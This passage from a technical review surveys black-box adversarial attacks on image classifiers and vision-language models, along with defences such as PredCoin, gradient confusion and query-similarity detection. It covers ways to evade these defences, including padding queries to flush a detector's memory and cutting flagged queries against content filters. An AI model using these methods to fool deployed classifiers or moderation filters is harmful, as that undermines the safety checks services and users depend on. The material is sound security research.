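On nine of the ten models, all except Claude Haiku 3.5, an image prepared without any feedback succeeded more often than an attack using up to 1,000 comparison queries. Comparisons are more useful as a second stage, but the gain varies widely. They added 19 successes out of 57 on Claude Opus 4 and 14 on Claude Haiku 3.5, but only one each on GPT-4o mini and the largest Qwen model.

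The second stage did not improve the attack on the smallest Qwen model because the model always chose the first image, even when Zhang and colleagues swapped the two. An attacker who put the current image first would never accept a change. The attack's three successes against this model with comparisons alone may therefore come from its initial random change. With one extra query per candidate, an attacker could expose such a bias by repeating each comparison in reverse order and keeping a change only if both answers favour it.

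On Llama-3.2-90B, the attack using comparisons succeeded on 16 images, but the attack using log-probabilities succeeded on only six. This is odd because log-probabilities carry more information and should help an attacker who uses them well. The log-probability attack may have been poorly suited to this model, or the accumulated squares may spoil some images whatever the model replies. A control with random choices would test the second explanation.

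Targeted attacks were harder. The final question in these attacks was whether the image contained the target object but not the original one. Comparisons produced no successes on the Qwen and Llama models, although an attack with log-probabilities could succeed on both families. Zhang and colleagues blame the models' weak reasoning, since the question combines two conditions. The similarity of the images may also contribute. When two nearly identical photographs both show a dog, neither looks more like a fish, so the model's choice between them is poor evidence of the tiny difference in their "fish" scores.

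The best targeted result was on GPT-5 mini, where the attack had already succeeded on 40 images (70.1%) before the comparisons began, and the comparisons raised that to 45 (79.0%).

### Are more capable models easier to attack?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models are easier to attack in this way because they are better at comparing images. The results for the Qwen family fit this claim, with 3, 12 and 27 successes out of 57 as the models get larger. With so few images, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, but the 26-point gap between the 7B and 72B models is unlikely to be due to chance.

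The other families do not show the same trend. Results for the two Llama models differ by one image. The attack succeeded on 20 images with GPT-5 mini, the newer OpenAI model, and on 29 with GPT-4o mini, a difference that could be due to chance. The trend reverses among the Claude models, where comparisons succeeded on 26 images with Haiku 3.5 but only eight with the more capable Sonnet 3.7. That difference is about 32 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16, so it is as well supported as the rise within the Qwen family. Comparisons succeeded on 15 images with Opus 4.

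With true log-probabilities as feedback, the attack succeeded on 93.0% of images with the 3B Qwen model and 82.5% with the 72B model. The 3B model's recognition was therefore easy to fool, and only its comparisons, which were useless to the attacker, protected it. A larger model can give an attacker better comparisons and still be harder to fool when the attacker has another source of feedback.

### Who writes the question

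All these attacks assume that the attacker controls the question. The final test in the image experiment, "Does this image contain a dog?", turns free text back into a yes-or-no answer. An attacker who can ask this question could also run RayS or HopSkipJump on the answers, without asking for any comparison. Zhang and colleagues compare their method with transfer and with log-probabilities, but not with an attack that uses only yes-or-no answers on the same images and budget, so their results don't show whether comparisons help an attacker more than those answers do.

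The question also affects what counts as an error. ImageNet labels include many individual dog breeds. A model that answers "no" when asked whether an image shows a Norwich terrier might still describe the same image as "a small brown terrier on a lawn". The attack would count as successful, although the description would satisfy most users.

White-box attacks suggest that an image that fools a model on one question often fails to do so on others. In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) altered images until a model answered "unknown" to one prompt, then tested them with other prompts for classification, captioning and questions about the image. They describe the transfer between prompts as "highly limited". Using several prompts during the search improved transfer, especially up to five, but ordinary attacks gained little from more than ten. *Attention Hijacking* (2026)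 also treats success on the original question and success on other questions as separate aims.

Luo and colleagues tested older models and required the exact word "unknown", a stricter goal than making a model miss a dog. Images from the transfer stage may also carry over to other questions better than images from the comparison stage, since the attacker builds them using image encoders, without a particular question. Confirming this would require a test with other questions.

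In many applications, the attacker cannot choose the prompt. A shop that captions its customers' photographs might send each one to a model with the fixed prompt "Describe this product". A customer can alter the photograph but can't ask the model for a rating or have it compare two versions. An attacker with separate access to the same model can run the search there and upload the finished image, but the image must still work when the shop's prompt replaces the attacker's.

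CE Attack has the same limitation with text. It tries to change the label that has the highest weight after the attacker's two prompts. With Llama-3-8B on AG News, this procedure labeled only about 62% of the original texts correctly. A company that asks the same model for a single word may get different labels for both the original and the altered text. To measure the risk to that company, a tester would send the altered texts through the company's own prompt and count an attack as successful only if the answer to that prompt changes from right to wrong.

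## Pipelines with hidden stages, random outputs and unequal query costs

A company's prompt is only one of the stages between a customer's input and the answer. Suppose a shop files uploaded photographs by animal. Its system might shrink each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, have a model describe it, have a parser pick the animal out of the description, and run a filter that can replace the result with a fallback such as "other". With t for the preprocessing, f for the model, h for the parser and r for the filter, the customer gets

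y = r(h(f(t(x)))),

and sees only x and y. Other systems chain several models, such as a speech recogniser whose transcript goes to a translator.

*Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) describes an image-labelling service in a similar way and notes that earlier work on black-box attacks typically left out the preprocessing. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) object more broadly in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that researchers usually test attacks on an isolated model, although deployed models are small parts of larger systems. One attack they review targets a detector of improper access to hospital records. The attacker makes extra requests as cover, which must also escape detection. The cover requests always escaped detection when the attacker knew the whole access log, but only 25% of the time when the attacker knew part of it.

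### Changes that never reach the model

The simplest way to shrink a photograph from 1,024 to 256 pixels a side is to keep one pixel from each 4-by-4 block. If an attacker changes only the other 15, the model receives the same image as before. The label stays the same, and the attacker can't tell whether the model withstood the change or never received it. Averaging each block can also cancel fine noise. If half the pixels in a block rise by 0.05 and the other half fall by 0.05, the average stays the same.

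Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured how much preprocessing hinders label-only attacks. They ran one such attack, HopSkipJump, on the image classifier ResNet-18 with and without preprocessing. The unaware attack ignores the preprocessing, while the aware attack works at the model's own input size and then finds the smallest change to the full-size photograph that produces the same model input. The table gives the average Euclidean distance between the original and altered images.

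| Preprocessing | Untargeted, unaware | Untargeted, aware | Targeted, unaware | Targeted, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – | 32.2 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 38.2 | 32.9 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 | 153.4 | 33.3 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 | 188.4 | 50.3 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 | 171.6 | 40.6 |

Nearest-pixel resizing keeps about one pixel in 21. If the attacker spreads noise evenly, the whole change is about 4.6 (√21) times as large as the part that reaches the model, which matches the rise from 3.6 to 16.5. Bilinear resizing mixes neighbouring pixels, so even an attacker who knows about the resizing has to change several pixels to move one model input. For example, if four pixels have equal weight, raising their average by 0.1 means raising all four by 0.1, a distance of 0.2.

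These distances partly reflect image size, because a larger image has more values to add up. The distances of 3.6 without preprocessing and 16.5 with nearest-pixel resizing both correspond to a typical change of about 2.4 brightness levels out of 255. The unaware attack's noise is therefore about equally strong in both cases, but with resizing it covers many more pixels. With bilinear resizing, the typical change rises to about 3.7 levels.

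Rounding and compression hinder the unaware attack even though they leave the image size unchanged. Its untargeted distance rose from 3.6 without preprocessing to 9.7 when the system rounded pixel values to 16 levels, and to 9.2 with JPEG compression at quality 60. An attacker who knew the preprocessing could favour changes that survive it and reached 3.1 and 1.5 respectively, both lower than without preprocessing. This may be because a pixel just below a rounding threshold needs only a tiny change to jump a full level. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* likewise treats the scaling step itself as a weakness, and reports that most defences of that step fail against an attack on the scaling and the classifier together.

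Knowing the stages doesn't always restore an attack's full strength. Sitawarin and colleagues also tested QEBA, a targeted attack related to HopSkipJump, on a chain that resized, cropped and compressed each image. The typical change was about 41 levels when the attack didn't account for the preprocessing and 22 when it did, compared with 13 without preprocessing. In their single-stage tests, QEBA stopped improving after about 10,000 queries, so more queries did not close the gap.

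Sitawarin and colleagues identify the preprocessing by guess and check. The attacker first uses about 40 queries to find two nearly identical images that get different labels, then guesses a preprocessor and alters both images in ways that it would erase. The labels can't change if the guess is right, but at least one probably will if it is wrong. On publicly hosted models, the method took about 49 queries on average when the attacker considered only common resizing settings, and 632 when the attacker considered any output size from 200 to 800 pixels. The test relies on repeatable labels, so it would need many repetitions on a system that samples its answers.

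Preprocessing also affects how well adversarial images transfer between models. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that attacks looked weaker when testers fed images into the target model without its usual resizing and cropping. In face recognition, where a detector first cuts out the face, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) reports that varying the preprocessing while building an adversarial image helps it transfer to systems with other detectors, but makes it slightly less effective against a system whose preprocessing the attacker already knew.

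*From Attack to Defense* found that light preprocessing undid the Boundary Attack on every dataset it tested. It attributes this to the attack's images sitting just past the decision boundary, where they should be especially fragile. It says SimBA's images also sit just past the boundary, but none of the preprocessing methods reduced SimBA's success much, so distance from the boundary can't be the whole explanation.

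### A default label that looks like success

At the other end of the pipeline, the parser can change the answer even if the model recognises the photograph. Suppose the shop's model must reply with a field named "animal" that contains one word, and the parser returns "other" when it can't find the field. If the model outputs "This looks like a dog, possibly a terrier" for an altered photograph, the parser finds no field and the system returns "other", which an untargeted attacker counts as a success.

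If the parser fails and returns the default label "other", the wrong label isn't evidence that the attack fooled the image model. The shop's pipeline has still misfiled the photograph, but a better parser would fix the problem and a more robust image model might not. If 40 of 200 altered photographs come back as "other" and 25 of these are logged as parser failures, the attack success rate is 20% for the pipeline and at most 7.5% for the model. An outsider, who can't see the logs, may be able to find the default label by sending a blank image, but this won't show which later answers were defaults.

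Language models sometimes break required formats. *ToolTweak* (2025), which used one model to rewrite descriptions of software tools, reports badly formatted JSON (a structured text format) at temperatures of 0.7 and above, but gives no rate.

### Missing answers

Some systems return a label only when the model's confidence reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the model has only two classes, "dog" and "fish". Its confidence in "dog" is 0.9 for the original photograph and falls by 0.1 for each unit the image moves toward a fish image, while its confidence in "fish" rises by the same amount. The system returns "dog" for the first 3 units, nothing from 3 to 5, and "fish" beyond 5. The class with the higher confidence changes at 4 units, where the system returns nothing.

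A binary search ends at 3 units if it counts a missing answer as success, and at 5 units if it counts one as failure. At 3 units, the model still assigns 60% to "dog". A boundary attack can use either edge of this no-answer range, but the model's top label changes only beyond 4 units.

A missing answer may also be unrelated to the image. If the attacker counts a random failure as a success, it can throw off a binary search like any other wrong verdict. Resending the query usually reveals that the failure was random. Errors such as "file too large" or "too many requests" mean that the model never saw the image, so the attacker should exclude them from the feedback signal.

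However, leaving out every missing answer can hide progress. Suppose an attacker wants a captioner to name a certain brand, and a filter withholds 80% of the captions that name it. A change to the image raises the true rate from 10% to 50%. Among 100 queries, the attacker sees the brand in 2 of 92 captions (2%) before the change and 10 of 60 (17%) after it. The share of withheld captions rises from 8% to 40%, which is a clearer signal, but only if the attacker knows what the filter blocks. If the filter withholds every caption with a brand name, the visible rate stays at zero.

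### Different answers to the same query

A language model normally draws each token at random from its probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how random the draw is. In theory, a temperature of zero always produces the most likely token (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025). In practice, small rounding differences in the hardware can change one token and then the text that follows (*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2025).

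Some services don't let users set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports this for GPT-5. In three runs on the same task, the overall success rate was always close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed for 10 of 43 requirements. A stable average is little help to an attacker working on one photograph, because the output for that photograph can still vary between queries.

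Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent the same prompts repeatedly to two small models and also tried reworded versions. The table gives the average word overlap between answers, which is the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

| Model | Temperature | Same prompt | Reworded prompts |
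|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

At a temperature of 0.7, rewording the prompt changed the answers only a little more than chance did. About 99% of answers to identical prompts differed in wording, so if any new wording counted as success, an untargeted attack would nearly always succeed without changing the input. The evidence is limited because Nicholson tested only two models on everyday text prompts and measured differences by word overlap, which counts a harmless paraphrase as a difference. The study also excluded errors and refusals, which would add to the variation an attacker sees.

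Even rare random answers damage label-only attacks. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) replaced a small share of a digit classifier's answers with random wrong labels. The table gives the median Euclidean distance divided by the square root of the number of pixels.

| Answers replaced | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
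| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

When one label in 20 was wrong, the distance between HopSkipJump's adversarial examples and the original inputs more than tripled. PopSkipJump replaces HopSkipJump's binary search with a statistical estimate of where the decision boundary lies and how noisy the answers are near it. It then calculates how many queries it needs to estimate the boundary's direction as accurately as HopSkipJump would without noise. Repeating each HopSkipJump query and taking the majority label helped, but it used more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump and still did worse on noisy answers.

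If the boundary is sharp and each verdict is wrong with probability ε, the number of probes needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)². An error rate of 10% requires about 1.6 times as many probes as error-free verdicts would, and an error rate of 40% requires 25 times as many.

When a system samples its labels, the boundary is where two labels are equally likely, so an image exactly on it gets the wanted label only half the time. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that PopSkipJump can return an image slightly on the wrong side. They used the classifier's true probabilities, which an attacker doesn't have, to correct for this when measuring distances.

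### The price of telling 10% from 15%

With free text, the attacker may have to compare two low rates. Suppose the captioner mentions a cat in 10% of its replies to the current photograph and in 15% of its replies to a new version. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two rates and p̄ their average. The usual formula for the number of queries per candidate is

n = (1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)².

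The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, which limits false alarms to 5% when the rates are equal. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it exists. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.15, n is about 685 queries per candidate, so comparing two candidates takes about 1,370. Telling 10% from 50% takes only about 20 queries per candidate, so a starting image that already produces the target fairly often is very useful.

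An attacker doesn't need this much certainty at every step. With 50 queries per candidate, the better of the two candidates scores higher about three times in four. A search can make progress at that rate, as HopSkipJump does by averaging many weak signals, but a search that keeps its best score has another problem.

Suppose the attacker tries 100 altered photographs, sends each one 50 times, and keeps the one whose captions mention a cat most often. If the true rate is 10% for all of them, the chosen photograph will still get about 11 captions in 50 that mention a cat, on average, or 22%, so the attack seems to have doubled the rate. Choosing the highest of many judge-model ratings inflates the result in the same way, but in this example the noise comes from the target system itself.

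The lucky score can then block real improvements. A new candidate with a true rate of 15% has only about a 6% chance of beating 11 mentions in 50 queries. To avoid getting stuck, the attacker has to occasionally remeasure the current best candidate and replace its old score.

The tester also has to measure the final success rate with fresh queries, not those used to choose the image. The number of queries should be fixed in advance, because stopping at the first success would again count lucky results. The tester should also send the unaltered photograph the same number of times for comparison. With 100 fresh queries, a true rate of 10% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. An image with a 10% success rate still fails nine times in ten if the shop captions each photograph once.

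### When some answers cost more

A query budget treats every query as equally expensive. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that this is wrong for security systems. A filter that flags an upload may also restrict the sender's account, while an upload it accepts has little consequence. They proposed the cost

Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

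where Q_total counts all queries, Q_flagged counts those that the system flags, c₀ is the basic cost of a query and c_flagged the extra cost of a flag. The label-only attacks of the time had not taken this difference into account. In tests on ResNet-50 that treated the original label as the flagged one, half or more of their queries drew a flag. For HopSkipJump it was 953 of 1,752, and for RayS 244 of 328.

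Binary search is one reason, since about half of its queries are flagged. In the earlier example, a noise image lies 10 units from the dog photograph, and the verdict changes 3.7 units from the photograph. If "dog" is the flagged answer, a binary search takes ten queries, about five of them flagged. The attacker can instead start at the noise image and approach the photograph in steps of 0.01, which takes about 630 queries, but only the last one is flagged. A compromise is to approach in steps of 0.32 until the first flag, go back one step, and continue in steps of 0.01. This takes about 43 queries, two of them flagged.

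Debenedetti and colleagues used searches of this kind to cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The largest reduction, from 4,975 flagged queries to 686, was for the attack that uses the distance objective of Cheng and colleagues. But the existing HopSkipJump attack already needed only 953, so the improvement over it was a factor of 1.4.

The increase in unflagged queries varied greatly between attacks. On ImageNet, the modified RayS made 2.4 times fewer flagged queries and 3.4 times more unflagged ones. Going by the reported medians, it saves money once a flag adds about half the basic cost of a query. The modified HopSkipJump made 1.6 times fewer flagged queries but about 1,400 times more unflagged ones, so it saves money only if a flag costs at least roughly 3,300 times as much as an ordinary query. Debenedetti and colleagues describe their attacks under the Euclidean norm as likely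 impractical. Their educated guess, based on the published rules of two social networks, is that a flag costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary query.

They also tested RayS on a commercial detector of adult images. The modified version needed 79 flagged queries instead of 172 to reach a noticeable median change of 32 brightness levels out of 255. The service accepts only ordinary image files, so the attacker could measure distances only in whole brightness levels. This may explain why the detector was harder to fool than the research models.

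*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) replaced this approach with one that works for any cost ratio. If a query that returns the original label costs c and any other query costs 1, the attacker divides the search interval at a fraction 1/(c + 1) from the end without the original label, instead of in the middle. With c = 1 this is binary search, and with c = 9 the first query on a 10-unit line is one unit from the noise image. As c grows without limit, the method becomes a search in small steps from that end. At c = 1,000, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as this method.

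They also changed how HopSkipJump estimates the boundary's direction. The attacker centres the probes slightly inside the low-cost region, so fewer get the high-cost answer. The attacker then gives the rarer answers more weight. If 90% of the probes are low-cost, each of those gets a weight of 0.1 and each high-cost probe gets −0.9. The table shows the median Euclidean distance that the original and modified HopSkipJump reached on one classifier for the same total query cost.

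| Cost of the original label | Total cost | HopSkipJump | Modified HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 2.24 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 2.77 | 2.39 |
| 100 | 150,000 | 4.66 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 23.72 | 12.28 |

The gain is small when query costs are similar, but the distance falls by about half when they differ greatly. Salmani and colleagues also report better results than the modified HopSkipJump of Debenedetti and colleagues at cost ratios of 10,000 and above, including when only flagged queries count. The direction estimate assumes that the boundary is nearly flat close to the current image, which may not hold for every model.

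### Costs that don't follow the goal

Both methods rely on the fact that, in a security classifier with two answers, the verdict with the higher query cost is also the one the attacker wants to escape. A single boundary therefore separates high-cost from low-cost answers and failure from success, so the attacker can approach the photograph from the low-cost side while still evading the classifier.

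When a system returns many labels or free text, the cost of a query may be unrelated to which side of the attacker's decision boundary it falls on. Suppose an attacker wants a captioner to describe a dog as a cat, and the service sends any caption that mentions a person for human review, which costs 50 times as much as an ordinary reply. If 5% of captions mention a person on both sides of the boundary between "dog" and "cat", the average query on either side costs 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.45 times as much as an ordinary reply. The cost ratio between the two sides is therefore 1, and ordinary binary search is best.

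If captions on the "dog" side mention a person 10% of the time, the average cost on that side is 5.9, and the ratio is about 1.7. An attacker could use this ratio in Salmani and colleagues' search and make the first cut 37% of the way from the cheap end. The saving would be small, and the attacker would first have to estimate both rates, partly by paying for expensive replies. If a service charges by reply length, the cost may vary even between identical queries.

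A targeted attack can reverse the relation. If the target label is the high-cost one, every success costs more than a failure. Salmani and colleagues say their method needs little change when the original label is the lower-cost answer. But with three or more labels, some failures may be low-cost and others high-cost, so a single cost ratio can no longer describe them all. Salmani and colleagues leave separate costs for each class, and tests on models that respond to images with text, to future work.

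The cost formula also works for free text if the attacker adds up the cost of each reply instead of counting flags. The search methods carry over only when high-cost replies are clearly more common on one side of the boundary. Otherwise, random sampling is likely to matter more. Telling a 10% rate from a 15% rate takes 1,370 queries, so if 5% of replies are high-cost, the attacker receives about 68 of them in a single comparison. Systems that watch for many similar queries add a cost that depends on the whole sequence of queries instead of any one reply.

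## Defences that limit or distort the feedback

A company can increase the number of queries these searches need without retraining its model, because it decides what each reply contains. The simplest measure is to return a label without its scores, which made the targeted attack by Ilyas and colleagues need about 54 times as many queries. But this doesn't move the decision boundary, so every adversarial example still works. Later label-only attacks also need far fewer queries, and an image prepared on a surrogate model may need only one.

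Withholding scores helps most when a classifier has many labels and the attacker wants it to return a particular one. It changes nothing for a detector that already returned only "yes" or "no", or for a captioner that returned only text.

Returning only labels also withholds confidence scores from honest users. A clinic, for example, couldn't send every answer below 90% confidence to a specialist.

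### What one bit still reveals

Users can recover some of this information if the service lets them choose a threshold. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) studies yes-or-no questions where the system hides its probability of "yes" but shows whether it reaches a threshold. Some language-model services make this possible through the logit_bias setting, which adds a constant to the score of a chosen token. To test a threshold of 0.8, the user subtracts ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, from the score of the "yes" token. If the model always picks the token with the higher score, it then answers "yes" only when the original probability was at least 0.8.

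With one such query per question, a user can check the model's calibration. Suppose the model's probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8 for 40% of one group of questions and exceeds 0.9 for 25% of a second group. About 15% of the probabilities then lie between 0.8 and 0.9. Suppose also that the probability exceeds the threshold and "yes" is correct for 33% of the first group and 22% of the second. Subtracting gives 11%, so "yes" is correct for about 11/15, or 73%, of the questions in this range. The model's probabilities there are around 85%, so it is overconfident.

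Plaud and colleagues tested this approach on four open language models, hiding the probabilities to imitate a restricted service. They also used the one-bit answers to fit a temperature, a single number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. With 1,024 questions for fitting, this gave over 98% of the improvement possible with full probabilities. Estimating the calibration error takes more data. According to their bounds, reducing the mean squared error to a tenth requires about 316 times as many questions with one-bit answers, and about 32 times as many with full probabilities.

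These results describe averages over many questions, whereas an attacker needs the score for one altered input. But Plaud and colleagues note that an attacker can find an input's probability by binary search, submitting it repeatedly with different thresholds, and ten queries narrow it to within 0.001. If a service hides probabilities but lets users set the threshold, an attacker can still recover each score with about ten times as many queries. The method works only if the service offers this setting and the question has two possible answers. It does not apply to captions, which have no single probability to compare with a threshold.

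### Returning "unknown"

A classifier can also return "unknown" when its confidence is low. The HopSkipJump paper proposed this defence, and Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2021) report in *PredCoin* that it works against targeted attacks but fails against untargeted ones. They don't explain the difference, but the position of the boundaries may explain it.

The table adds a stricter threshold to the earlier example, in which confidence starts at 0.9 for "dog" and shifts to "fish" at 0.1 per unit of distance.

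| Confidence threshold | "Dog" ends at | "Fish" begins at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 units | 4 units |
| 0.6 | 3 units | 5 units |
| 0.8 | 1 unit | 7 units |

A targeted attacker must change the input more, because the system now has to be confident in the chosen class. The defence makes untargeted attacks easier, since a smaller change is enough to remove the label "dog".

An attack that gets the label "unknown" succeeds if the system then accepts the input, as when a filter lets uncertain uploads through. If the filter sends them to a human reviewer instead, the attacker still needs a confident wrong label, though when there are many classes, an untargeted attacker can aim for whichever wrong one is easiest to reach.

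A high threshold also hurts honest users, because the system returns "unknown" for ordinary photographs with a confidence of 0.7. The rule works for detectors and for classifiers with many labels, but it is harder to apply to captions. If a captioner gives "a dog on a sofa" and "a dog on a couch" a probability of 0.4 each, neither reaches a threshold of 0.6, although they mean the same thing and have a combined probability of 0.8.

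### PredCoin and random labels

PredCoin, a defence proposed by Guo and colleagues, returns unreliable labels only when an attacker seems to be probing the decision boundary. HopSkipJump probes the boundary with inputs whose two most likely classes have nearly equal probabilities. PredCoin uses a small second network to flag inputs that look like these probes, based on the three highest class probabilities. For flagged inputs, the system returns the second most likely label half the time.

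If every verdict is a coin toss, each probe in HopSkipJump's average has an expected weight of zero, so the average contains no information about the boundary. The second network failed to detect 2.4% of HopSkipJump's queries on CIFAR-10. If those misses were random and the defence answered the detected queries with coin tosses, 48.8% of verdicts would be wrong, and the attacker would need about 1,700 times as many probes by the earlier formula for noisy verdicts.

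The table shows the loss in ordinary accuracy and the median Euclidean distance that HopSkipJump reached after 50,000 queries.

| Dataset | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Distance without PredCoin | Distance with PredCoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.17 | 1.51 | 2.43 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.36 | 0.45 | 1.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.16 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet | 6.31 | 0.84 | 7.21 |

On ImageNet, the distance rose more than eightfold to 7.21, but that is a typical change of less than five brightness levels out of 255. The attack was also still improving, since the distance had been 8.43 after 30,000 queries. Under the maximum-change norm, the defence did better, raising the median on ImageNet from 0.006 to 0.122, or about 31 levels.

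Accuracy on ImageNet falls by 6.31 points, which is a large loss. Since the system changes the labels of half the images it flags, it must flag at least 12.6% of ordinary photographs to lose that much. These are mostly photographs the classifier is already unsure about. The same photograph may also get different labels on different days.

Repeating a query and taking the majority label fails here, because flagged probes on both sides of the boundary get the two labels equally often. But repetition does show whether the system is choosing labels at random, since five identical queries would then all return the same label only one time in 16. An attacker can therefore find the edge of the region where answers are random and follow that edge instead of the original boundary.

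Guo and colleagues found that PredCoin stopped working when an attack sent five or more copies of each query, although the resulting images got a wrong label only half the time. They then replaced the coin flip with a fixed rule based on the model's internal response to the image, so that identical queries always get the same answer. This version withstood the repeated-query attack but lost slightly more accuracy, 6.71 points on ImageNet. Their test used identical copies, and copies with tiny differences could trigger the rule differently, giving the attacker varied answers to average again.

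An attacker who knows the second network can look for probes it won't flag. In tests, only about 6% of probes could avoid it, and this attack did worse than the ordinary version in most settings.

The same method would work for a detector with two answers. The published tests cover untargeted attacks on classifiers with 10 to 1,000 labels. The method doesn't carry over easily to free text, because the runner-up to "a dog on a sofa" may be "a dog on a couch", and swapping them would hardly affect an attacker who scores captions by meaning.

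### Gradient confusion

In October 2026, Javeri and colleagues published a defence for classifiers that return scores. It never changes the top label, but it alters the probabilities so that changes in the reported margin mislead the attacker. Suppose a small change to the photograph lowers the true lead of "dog" over "wolf" from 0.60 to 0.58. The defended system might report leads of 0.45 before the change and 0.46 after it, so an attacker using hill climbing would discard a change that helped.

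For each query, the system calculates how each class score changes with each pixel value. It then searches for probabilities that turn the gradient of the lead as far as possible from its true direction, while limiting the sum of the absolute changes in probability to 0.5. This adds about 15% to the running time.

If a defence always gives the same reply to the same image, averaging repeated replies doesn't help the attacker. If it instead adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each margin, the attacker can detect a difference of 0.01 between two images' margins by averaging about 800 replies per image.

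The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 with at most 1,000 queries. Random logit scaling multiplies the class scores by a random factor before turning them into probabilities. AAA, an earlier defence, makes the reported margin rise and fall in waves as the true margin changes.

| Attack and norm | No defence | Random logit scaling | AAA | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, Euclidean | 87.8% | 12.8% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
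| Square, maximum change | 99.4% | 47.3% | 43.4% | 30.7% |
| SignAttack, maximum change | 99.0% | 21.1% | 32.1% | 14.5% |

Gradient confusion does best in all three tests, though not on every model. AAA did better on a vision transformer for ImageNet, where Square Attack under the maximum-change norm succeeded on 26.7% of images, compared with 33.8% with gradient confusion. Attacks that still succeed against gradient confusion do so quickly. Successful Square attacks in the second row took an average of 11 queries, compared with 112 without a defence. Misleading feedback can't protect an image that the model misclassifies after almost any large enough change.

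Javeri and colleagues prove that a hill climber taking tiny random steps makes the wrong decision with a probability of at least θ/180°, where θ is the angle between the true gradient and the one implied by the replies. On ten ImageNet photographs, the angle ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, with many near 50°, where the minimum error rate is 28%. An angle above 90° would send the search backwards on average. At the measured angles, the attacker still gets useful information, but less per query.

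Their other theorem is weaker evidence. It gives an upper limit on how much gradient remains after a given number of steps and shows that the defence can raise this limit. A higher limit permits a slower attack but does not prove that the attack will be slower.

A more serious limitation is that the defence always returns the true top label, so it has no effect on label-only attacks. In the ResNet-50 tests by Javeri and colleagues, SignAttack succeeded on 20.2% of images with gradient confusion, while the label-only DPAttack reached 97.5% on an undefended ResNet-50 within the same limits. An attacker could therefore ignore the scores and use DPAttack. At most, the defence forces attackers back to label-only methods, which a company could also do by withholding the scores.

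On the vision transformer, averaging ten replies succeeded on 24.0% of images, and an attack that reverses direction when progress stalls succeeded on 30.1%. Both attacks are meant to overcome defences, but neither was designed for gradient confusion, and averaging identical replies wastes queries. The paper doesn't give the norm used in these tests, but if it was the maximum-change norm, both attacks did worse than the ordinary Square Attack.

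Users keep the correct top label but get less accurate probabilities. On ImageNet, the absolute changes added up to 0.58 on average, more than the intended limit of 0.5, perhaps because the system rescales the probabilities after the search. A change of this size could lower a confidence of 0.90 to 0.61. Accuracy figures don't measure this distortion, and a clinic that uses a 90% threshold might be better off without the score.

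The method as published doesn't work with two classes, because its approximation of the gradient has the same direction whatever probabilities the system returns, and only the length changes. It also can't be applied to a captioner that returns no probabilities.

### Detecting similar queries

A system can instead look for attacks across a sequence of inputs, since most attacks send many nearly identical ones. Eykholt and colleagues tested Blacklight, a detector that turns each image into a short fingerprint designed to match those of similar images. Blacklight raises an alert when a new fingerprint matches one in its memory, which held the last 50 queries in their tests.

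Without a detector, Square Attack succeeded in all 100 trials on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, using an average of 63 queries. The Blacklight detector caught it in 76 trials, after an average of 17 queries. On a classifier trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust, Blacklight caught 87 of 100 attacks. Fooling the more robust classifier took more queries, which gave the detector more chances to find a match.

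Attackers can weaken this defence by sending unrelated images between their probes, so that earlier probes drop out of the detector's memory. Eykholt and colleagues report success rates of almost 100% when the attacker sent enough unrelated images. This requires more queries, and an attacker who underestimates the length of the memory still triggers an alert. Eykholt and colleagues argue that more sophisticated published evasion methods have similar drawbacks. Attackers can also prepare the image on a surrogate model, which they could train on replies to ordinary queries, so that the detector has no sequence of probes to find.

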